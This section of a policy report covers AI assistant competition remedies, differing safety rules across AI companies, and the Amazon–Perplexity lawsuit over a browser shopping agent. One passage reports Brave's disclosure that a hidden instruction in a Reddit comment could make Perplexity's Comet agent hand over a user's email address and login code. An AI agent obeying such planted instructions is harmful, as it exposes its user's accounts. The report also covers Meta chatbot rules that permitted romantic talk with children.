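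### What each remedy asks of a regulator

The remedies differ in how much a regulator has to know about the product and how long it has to keep watching.

| Remedy | Example | What the regulator has to decide | What it has to keep checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restore access | WhatsApp | What the old terms were | Prices and refusals |
| Create access | Android | Which functions to open, how well they must work and who qualifies | Whether rivals' assistants work as well as Gemini, in every new version |
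| Separate prices | Teams | How big the discount should be | Prices, and whether rivals get the same information |
| Limit contracts | Gemini on other makers' phones | Which terms shut rivals out | Contracts, payments and unwritten conditions |
| Rank fairly | Google Search | Which results are separate services and which rivals are similar | Every redesign of the page |

Restoring access is the simplest remedy because the platform has already shown that it can provide it. The hardest question is the price of access once the temporary order ends. Creating access needs engineers as well as lawyers. The European Commission will monitor Android closely for two years, during which Google must report regularly on its progress. Wolters Kluwer argues that the decision still leaves Google some control over access, because Google helps to decide which assistants get the most sensitive functions. A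 regulator that wants to prevent this has to understand security well enough to overrule Google.

Price separation needs no technical tests if the regulator only wants the product sold both with and without the AI model, but the right discount for the version without it changes as models get cheaper to run. If the discount is too small, it has little effect, as when Microsoft sold Windows without its media player. A discount that is too large makes the platform sell its main product for less than customers would pay.

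Contract limits are probably the easiest for a court to handle, though payments are hard to follow when two companies trade in both directions. Scott Morton cites reports that Apple will pay Google about $1 billion a year for Gemini, while Google pays Apple more than $20 billion a year in connection with search. Google could make Gemini free, or even pay Apple to use it, by raising the search payment, and a regulator that looked only at the Gemini contract would miss this.

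Ranking duties require the most judgement. PPC Land reports that the decision on Google Search runs to 153 pages. When the European Commission announced the fine, it was still assessing Google's changes to shopping advertisements and sports results. Google can redesign its page faster than officials can write a decision, so the Commission needs either a principle that covers new designs or a permanent team to review them.

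The search experiment suggests that rivals gain most when people try their products. Access orders and contract limits only make that possible. Ranking duties and changed defaults lead people to rivals more directly, but ranking duties are harder to supervise, and changed defaults force some users to start with a product they like less. A choice screen falls between these two groups of remedies, and its effect depends on details that a regulator would have to set in advance, such as who sees it and what happens to the old button.

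From August 2027, rival assistants should have access to the same functions as Gemini on Android phones in the EU, but no new placement. Google need not offer this access in most other countries. If the maker of a rival assistant shared its usage data, as Mozilla did, researchers could compare the two groups of countries and measure how access alone affects usage.

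## Whose safety standards reach users

Every AI assistant works under rules that its maker wrote. These rules determine whether it will flirt with a 14-year-old, what the company does with people's conversations, and how much testing a new model gets before release. Few users read them. A company that controls which assistant people see first may therefore also control which safety rules apply to them. That argument has four steps:

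1. Most people use the assistant that their phone, search engine or messaging app puts in front of them.
2. Each assistant follows its maker's rules.
3. The rules differ in ways that matter.
4. So whoever controls placement controls which rules apply to most people.

The first step is the weakest, and the conclusion is only as strong as that step. The search experiments found that inertia keeps many people with a default, but ChatGPT reached a billion users without its own phone operating system, and Meta AI had a small share after most of a year inside WhatsApp. The second step is broadly true, though two companies can share the job. Google trained the model behind the new Siri, for example, and Apple decides what Siri may do with it. Apple can block a topic, but it has much less control over habits the model acquired in training. There is good evidence for the third step.

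A platform owner can also impose rules on assistants it does not make, which affects even people who never open the built-in assistant. Google may require a security certificate before an assistant gets the most sensitive Android functions, and Apple and Google decide which apps their stores carry. In January 2026 three American senators asked both companies to remove Grok and X from their stores after Grok generated sexualised images of real people.

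### How the rules differ

Age limits are the simplest example. In 2025 Anthropic required users of Claude to be 18, OpenAI allowed ChatGPT from 13, and Google began to let younger children use Gemini if a parent switched it on.

In August 2025 Reuters published parts of an internal Meta document, more than 200 pages long, on what the company's chatbots could say. Under the document, a chatbot could engage a child in "romantic or sensual" conversations. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine, said the examples were mistakes that contradicted its policies, and removed them after Reuters asked about them. Two weeks later Meta said it was training its chatbots to avoid romantic conversations with teenagers and not to discuss self-harm, suicide or eating disorders with them. In October it announced controls that would let parents block private chats with its AI characters (chatbots with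 invented personalities). In January 2026 it suspended teenagers' access to those characters while it built a new version, but left the main Meta AI assistant available to them.

Meta's chatbots run on Instagram, Facebook and WhatsApp, so one internal document set the limits for children on three of the world's largest platforms. Parents could not compare the document with a competitor's rules because it was secret. Meta changed it under pressure from journalists and politicians, and competition from other assistants played no visible part.

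Privacy rules differ too. Since 16 December 2025 Meta has used people's conversations with Meta AI to choose the posts and advertisements they see. It left out the EU, Britain and South Korea, so a user's country affects their privacy as much as the assistant they choose.

#### The AI Safety Index

The latest broad comparison is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. Its staff gathered evidence up to 3 June on nine companies and 37 indicators, using public documents, safety benchmarks, news reports and a questionnaire that five of the companies answered. Seven outside experts then graded the areas they knew from A to F against fixed standards. They could weigh the indicators as they saw fit, and the institute averaged their grades.

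| Area | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall (4.3 is the maximum) | C+ (2.66) | C (2.28) | C (2.01) | D+ (1.32) |
| Testing for dangerous abilities | C+ | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| Current harms | B- | C | C | D- |
| Published safety plans | B- | C+ | C | C- |
| Preparation for AI beyond human ability | D+ | D+ | D | F |
| Governance and accountability | B | C | C- | D+ |
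| Openness | B+ | B- | B- | D+ |

Current harms is the area closest to a user's experience, and it includes benchmark results, privacy and the handling of serious incidents. Meta received a D- in this area, while two Chinese companies, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, received a C-.

Microsoft has no grade because the index mainly covers companies with the most capable models. Copilot users can learn something about the underlying models from the grades for OpenAI and Anthropic, but nothing about the rules Microsoft adds.

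The index depends heavily on company disclosures, most of which the institute cannot verify. One indicator records whether a company answered the institute's own questionnaire. Another records whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement, organised by the institute, that called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it is safe. A careful company could disagree with that statement. The small difference between OpenAI and Google therefore means little. Meta's lower score is more informative because Meta trails the other three companies in all six areas, though by only one notch in two of them.

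Companies with large consumer platforms score about the same as those without. Google, Meta, Alibaba and xAI, which run such platforms or have owners that do, average 1.2, and the other five companies average 1.3. Neither Anthropic, which came first, nor Mistral, which came last, has a search engine, phone system or messaging app.

#### Who signed the EU code

The EU published a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. The code gives developers a recognised way to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright and, for the most powerful models only, safety and security. The Commission's first list of signatories, in August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the law.

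Mistral signed but ranks last in the index, which suggests that signing is weak evidence of careful practice. Meta's refusal to sign does not exempt it from the Act, so it must show that it complies in some other way.

### Amazon and Perplexity's shopping agent

Platform owners sometimes give safety as the reason for keeping a rival's AI out. Amazon did so in a lawsuit against Perplexity, whose web browser, Comet, includes an optional agent called the Assistant that can shop for its user.

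If a customer asks the Assistant to reorder the dog food she bought in March, it takes a screenshot of the Amazon page in her browser, where she is logged in, and sends it to Perplexity's servers. The servers send back an instruction on where to click, and the process repeats until the order is complete.

#### What Amazon objected to

As Judge Smith (2026) explains in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, the dispute centred on identification. A browser identifies itself to each website in a short line of text, and Perplexity chose not to use that line to signal that an AI agent was active. Amazon wanted the signal, which would also have let it block the Assistant. Before Comet's release, Amazon had told Perplexity's chief executive that Perplexity's AI products could not enter Amazon's store, so it would probably have blocked the Assistant if Perplexity had identified it.

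According to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Amazon put up a technical barrier on 19 August 2025, and within 24 hours Perplexity released a version of Comet that got past it. In a letter of 31 October, Amazon's lawyer accused Perplexity of covertly intruding into Amazon's store (Kaba 2025, *Demand to Cease and Desist*). Amazon sued in November. It said a trespass is no less unlawful because it "involves code rather than a lockpick" (Insurance Journal 2025). Perplexity called the legal threats bullying. It also argued, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), that Amazon wanted to suppress a product that undermines its advertising and upselling.

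Perplexity's account of Amazon's motive is plausible. Amazon charges sellers for prominent places in its search results, and those places are worth less to sellers if an agent goes straight to the product a customer wants. Amazon also has its own shopping agents. Its assistant Rufus can buy an item when the price falls to a level the customer has set, and a feature called Buy for Me orders goods from other companies' websites. In January 2026 CNBC reported complaints from small retailers who had found their products listed through Amazon's tools without their consent. Amazon said they could opt out.

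#### The rulings

Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, and a similar Californian law. On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney ordered Perplexity to keep its agents out of Amazon's customer accounts and destroy the data they had collected, though she had called the decision a close one. The appeals court suspended the order while it considered the case, then overturned the order on 4 August.

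The hacking law punishes anyone who intentionally "accesses" a computer without permission, and the appeals judges read access as entering the system. Comet runs on the customer's machine, and Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's. The judges concluded that the customer enters Amazon's store, using the Assistant as her tool. They added that because the statute is mainly a criminal law, Amazon's reading could have made ordinary shoppers liable for helping Perplexity break in.

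They also thought Amazon's evidence of harm was weak. Several security researchers had reported risks in Comet, but according to Perplexity, Amazon's own expert could not fully reproduce them and Perplexity had dealt with them. Only one example in the expert's declaration involved a shopping site, and that site was not Amazon's. Amazon also cited statements that the Assistant might not choose the best price or delivery option. Smith found this harm too abstract, and thought it unclear how far customers would hold the Assistant responsible, since they had chosen to use it.

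The ruling is narrow, as the judges left open whether Perplexity might be liable under other laws, or if the facts about how much it controls the Assistant were different. They said Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, concludes that retailers can still write such rules but can't rely on hacking laws to exclude agents that run on a shopper's own machine.

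Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider its ruling, calling Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless" (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). The court left the ruling in place on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

Amazon then turned to contract law. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports that on 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of telling the appeals court something its own servers contradicted. If Amazon proves that, the facts behind the August ruling could change. The evening before, Amazon had begun to block Muse, a new agent from Meta, which had itself shut rival assistants out of WhatsApp. Amazon did so after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the product.

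Amazon compares shopping agents to food delivery apps, which it says should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. The comparison fits a service that lists Amazon's products and takes orders from the public better than it fits Comet. A Comet customer has her own browser place the order through her own account, much as she might ask a friend to do it.

### Telling a safety reason from a pretext

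Whether Amazon's safety concerns were sincere could decide the outcome of a competition case, but the judges in the Perplexity case did not have to settle it, because the question there was who had entered Amazon's computers.

In Apple's dispute with Epic Games, the maker of *Fortnite*, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted in 2021 that Apple's control over which apps people can install on iPhones helps to protect them, and an appeals court agreed in 2023. She also ordered Apple to let apps link to outside ways to pay. Apple allowed the links but added a full-screen warning and a new commission. In April 2025 she held Apple in contempt, partly because internal messages showed that staff had chosen words for the warning for sounding scary. Italian judges relied on similar evidence in the Android Auto case, where a Google document pointed to a policy choice rather than a security concern.

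Internal documents are not always so frank, and a company can have both a real safety concern and a commercial motive. A more useful question is whether the restriction would make sense if the owner gained nothing from it, and several facts can help a court answer it.

Amazon says agents should respect a seller's decision about whether to take part, but its own Buy for Me feature reportedly listed retailers that had made no such decision. This undermines Amazon's appeal to that principle, but it doesn't answer the company's security claim.

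Another question is whether people with nothing to gain share the concern. In August 2025 the browser company Brave showed that a hidden instruction in a Reddit comment could make Comet hand over a user's email address and login code. Brave competes with Comet, but it published its method so that others could check it. On 30 November 2026 Chen (2026), in *Perplexity hit with class action lawsuit over Comet browser's privacy lapse*, reported a lawsuit over whether a Comet setting meant to control access to users' browsing history works. No court has ruled on it yet. Brave's finding and the lawsuit suggest that worries about Comet do not come only from Amazon's interests.

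A court can also ask whether a milder measure would deal with the risk.

| Amazon's objection to agents | Support so far | Milder measure than a ban |
|---|---|---|
| They hide what they are | Perplexity did not signal that its agent was active | Require a label, and do not block agents merely for carrying it |
| Attackers could hijack them | Researchers found flaws in Comet, none shown on Amazon's site | A security test that Amazon's own agents also take |
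| Muse appears to store customers' login details | Amazon's observation, but Meta says it cannot see passwords | A limited login that can place orders but not change an address |
| They may choose a worse price or delivery option | Statements that the appeals court found weak | A notice to the customer |
| They skip Amazon's personalised pages | Amazon's own statement | None, since this is a commercial objection |

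The first row is the hardest to resolve. Amazon needs the label to spot a faulty agent quickly, but Perplexity has reason to refuse the label as long as Amazon uses it to block every agent. A court could order Perplexity to label its agent and, at the same time, order Amazon to exclude that agent only for specific misconduct.

If a platform owner would allow the same risk for a fee, safety was probably not the reason for its ban. Meta, for example, replaced its WhatsApp ban with a fee.

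The burden of proof can settle cases when the evidence is thin. American courts expect the plaintiff to rebut the owner's reason for excluding a rival, as in the Microsoft case, while EU law requires the owner to prove it. The European rule suits security disputes better, because only the owner can see the records of attacks. But it can force an owner to wait for evidence of harm before acting on a new danger. Letting the owner exclude a rival temporarily, with a deadline for proof, would reduce that problem.

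### Does concentration make AI safer?

Suppose each maker of an assistant has a 10% chance each year of making a serious mistake in its rules for teenagers. If one assistant serves everyone, there is a 10% chance that a mistake reaches every teenager. If five equally careful makers each serve a fifth of users, there is a 41% chance that at least one of them makes a mistake, but almost no chance that all five do. The average number of teenagers affected is the same in both cases.

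If one of five assistants makes a mistake, parents can move a child to another, and journalists and regulators can see that the other four behave better. People may not realise that anything else is possible if there is only one assistant. But a regulator has to deal with mistakes about four times as often when there are five companies.

This example assumes all the makers are equally careful. If small ones are much less careful than large ones, concentration protects people. The index offers some support for that, since Mistral and DeepSeek received failing grades while Google and OpenAI were near the top. Mistral is also one of the companies that the Commission's order on Google's search data could help. But size does not guarantee care, since xAI also failed despite having one of the world's richest owners.

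Supervision is also easier with fewer companies. A regulator can study three assistants closely, and a large company has the money to pay for harm it causes. That advantage shrinks if a company becomes so important that governments hesitate to restrict it. According to MLex (2026), Ribera warned in June 2026 that economic, technological and informational power was concentrating "in the very same few hands".

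Assistants with different names may make the same mistakes if they all run on Gemini. An order that opens a phone to rival assistants reduces the risk of shared mistakes only if those assistants use different models.

#### Competition and haste

A company under pressure from rivals may release a model before it has finished testing it. For example, two developers might each have to choose between releasing now and testing for three more months. If both test, each earns $100 million. If only one tests, it earns $60 million and the other earns $130 million. If neither tests, each earns $80 million. Each company earns more by releasing now, whatever the other does, but both would earn more if they both tested than if they both released now.

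Competition may be weakening AI companies' safety commitments. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached dangerous limits, and that some cited what competitors might do. It also reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind have said they would support a pause, but only if the other leading companies stopped too. ABC7 New York's *AI safety debate intensifies after new warnings from tech leaders* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in a September 2026 essay that AI companies should slow down.

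One solution is for rivals to agree to delay their products, but competition law normally forbids them from limiting supply together. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption so that they can coordinate a slowdown. The administration's phrase "moat-digging" implies that the companies want protection from newcomers. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, has questioned the sincerity of companies that ask for more safety rules and an exemption at the same time (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). His suspicion is reasonable, since an agreement among today's leaders could preserve their lead. But one would also expect this request from companies in the situation of the two developers.

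Ribera takes a more favourable view of competition. Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* reports that she argued at a New York conference on 17 September 2026 that competition reduces the risks of AI, and that she also raised the need to regulate AI companies. An American official at the conference said enforcers would have to hear more about proposals to cooperate on safety before deciding whether they were a problem. Ribera does not treat competition as a substitute for safety law. CADE Project's *European competition chief says she does not support ‘stop-the-clock’ moves* reports that in September 2025 she rejected calls to delay the AI Act.

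Ribera's view and the worry about haste partly concern different contests. The companies in the example race to build more powerful models, while platform cases are about which assistant people find on a phone or in an app. Letting a small assistant back onto WhatsApp hardly changes the race to build more powerful models. But the two contests affect each other, because a developer with a secure place on billions of phones can wait, while one that fears losing its place may hurry. Google had such a place in May 2024 and still launched AI Overviews across the United States with flaws that soon led some people to get answers suggesting they put glue on pizza. ChatGPT's popularity was a likely reason for the hurry, and the error reached more people because so many use Google.

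Competition also improves only the qualities users can notice. Users notice a wrong recipe at once, but they cannot see how thoroughly a company tested a model or what the company's internal rules allow. If companies published their rules and test results, they could compete on them.

#### Competition among sources of ideas

An assistant's rules on content also affect what people learn about the world. Stucke's *AI, Antitrust, and the Marketplace of Ideas* starts from an old American principle that the truth is more likely to emerge when people hear from many independent sources. A search page shows several sources, whereas an assistant usually gives one answer.

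In September 2025, a few days after the killing of the American activist Charlie Kirk, Stucke asked two assistants to compare it with the political assassinations of the 1960s. Gemini wrote eight paragraphs, while Meta AI wrote two sentences and advised checking the news. Stucke thinks the answers differed mainly because Gemini drew on recent web pages and Meta AI seemed not to.

He concludes that rival assistants must either rely on Google for recent events or fall behind. Google receives nine times as many searches a day as its competitors combined. If he is right, users could choose among several assistants and still get news selected by Google's search engine. He may overstate how much rivals depend on Google, since Microsoft has its own search engine and OpenAI can draw on others, but those engines have much less data on rare questions. The EU's order on search data is meant to narrow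 that gap.

Stucke does not expect more competition alone to solve the problem. Companies that earn money from targeted advertising compete for attention, so a new entrant with the same business model has the same reason to show people whatever keeps them watching. This applies to AI assistants to the extent that advertising funds them. Subscriptions reward a company for being useful, though they may also reward it for telling customers what they like to hear.

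### What competition law leaves to other laws

Competition law can give people a choice of assistants, but it does not require any of them to be safe. The WhatsApp order covers access and price, so an assistant with lax rules for teenagers has the same right to return as one with strict rules. The Android certificate covers resistance to attacks but not what an assistant may say to a child.

Minimum standards have to come from other laws. The EEAS's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, a statement by the EU's diplomatic service, describes the AI Act as a uniform set of rules across the single market that intervenes only where the risk is too high. For assistants, the Act works mainly at three levels:

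- **Any assistant.** It must not exploit people's vulnerabilities, including their age, in ways that are likely to cause significant harm. People must also be able to tell that they are dealing with a machine.
- **Any general-purpose model.** Its developer has to document how the model works, respect copyright and publish a summary of the training data.
- **The most powerful models.** Their developers must also test for serious risks, reduce them, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

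Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were already on the market in August 2025 into compliance.

Rules like these also address rushed releases. In the example of the two developers, each company earns $100 million if the law requires both to test for three months, and they need neither an agreement nor an exemption from competition law. The rule would have to apply to everyone who could take their customers, including developers abroad. The EU can require the testing of any company that sells in Europe, but it cannot stop a developer from releasing sooner elsewhere.

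The United States has no equivalent federal law. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the most advanced models, and the Future of Life Institute used these laws as a reference for its graders. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concludes from the index that the companies' voluntary system has started to erode before governments have created a durable alternative.

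The AI Act sets no minimum age for chatbots and does not list the subjects they must avoid with teenagers, so it leaves much to the companies. To act against a rule like the one in Meta's 2025 document, an authority would first have to learn that the rule existed. It would then probably have to show that the chatbot exploited children's age and was likely to cause them significant harm.
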